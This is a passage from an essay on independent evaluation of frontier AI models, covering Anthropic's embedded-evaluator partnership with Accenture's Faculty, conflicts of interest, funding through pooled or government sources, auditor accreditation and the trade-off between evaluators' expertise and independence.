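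Accenture has much better access but weaker independence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. The evaluators have access similar to that of employees, so they can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

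This access could take outside checks beyond AAL-1. An embedded evaluator might notice that a team had run an unwelcome test and left it out of the report, which SecureBio could hardly discover from four days with a model. But this only helps the public if she can tell somebody. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. If Anthropic can stop her from publishing, her role is effectively that of an internal auditor, even though she works for another organization.

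On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluators find. These conditions allow Anthropic to fund Accenture directly, provided Accenture is paid whatever it concludes. Accenture's other partnership is harder to reconcile with them. NPR reported that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict and that Anthropic did not respond to its request for comment.

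Accenture's size counts in its favour, because it would survive losing Anthropic as a client, while a small non-profit might depend on one or two developers for most of its work. The parent company's size is less reassuring if the people who supervise the evaluation are also responsible for the sales partnership, or if the work matters a great deal to Faculty. Accenture could reduce the conflict by giving the two businesses separate managers and not tying the evaluators' pay to sales to or with Anthropic.

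Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once, and it promised to name more within weeks, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. It was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. If METR and Accenture saw the same records, METR could question findings that Accenture had a commercial reason to play down. Accenture will do similar work for other developers. That would let it compare their practices, but it could also carry one company's secrets to its rivals, a risk that Charnock and colleagues describe.

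Readers can judge embedded evaluation by what the evaluators publish. The most telling sign would be a finding that Anthropic plainly didn't want, in a report it had no power to block.

### Who pays evaluators and who picks them

Anthropic says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that AI companies would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. Philanthropy now fills much of the gap, but it is unpredictable and too small.

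Pooling makes an evaluator's income depend less on any one developer. If ten companies contribute equally, each provides only a tenth of the fund. But the companies share some interests. None wants evaluators to insist on 20 business days, for instance, and if the industry ran the fund, it could quietly favor evaluators who don't. The companies should therefore pay without deciding who gets the money.

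Governments can also pay evaluators. SecureBio has worked for the European Commission and has had a contract from the American government's AI centre. Public money removes the commercial pressure but exposes evaluators to political pressure, and a government can cut the budget of an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

Accreditation addresses evaluators' competence more than money. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with different grades of certificate and endorsements for specialties such as biology. They want an "auditor of auditors" to oversee it, modelled on the non-profit board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve this body's standards. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would give evaluators a reason to avoid careless work. Somebody would still have to judge the standards, but relying on a body that depends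 on no developer for access or income would be better than relying on an evaluator's own disclosure.

Under accreditation, a developer can still pick the most lenient evaluator on the list. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to limit this. A regulator could go further and assign the evaluator, as the European Commission can when it appoints experts to examine a model under the AI Act. The regulator could also set the length of the test, which neither pooled funding nor accreditation would do. But a regulator with poor judgement or a political motive could assign the wrong people, and the developer couldn't replace them.

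These remedies would have little effect on a developer that doesn't need an outside evaluation. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, particularly for defence and health. They also want governments to settle questions about insurance for AI risks, which might lead insurers to ask for audits too. A developer that needs an auditor's report to win a contract could no longer expect evaluators to accept only four days.

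The people who know enough to evaluate these models have often worked with the companies that build them. "You really [have] got to have people who have expertise," Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR, and their careers will probably have overlapped. Excluding everyone with ties could leave independent evaluators who lack the expertise to notice that a model has better tools available.

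Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Expertise in this field quickly becomes outdated. They count a system as "frontier" if it is at most a year behind the best, so someone who waited a year might return with detailed knowledge of models that barely still qualify. The five-year bar that the Oxford researchers want for their review panel would mean losing far more expertise.

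The conflict between expertise and independence is worse for some of the four checks than for others. Judging whether a team got a model to perform as well as it can takes recent, specialised experience, and it may be worth accepting evaluators with disclosed ties to AI companies to get it. Checking whether a company changed its pass mark after seeing the results, or left two of its three studies out of the report, mostly takes access to dated records. An accountant who has never trained a model could do that, and many accountants have no ties to AI companies.
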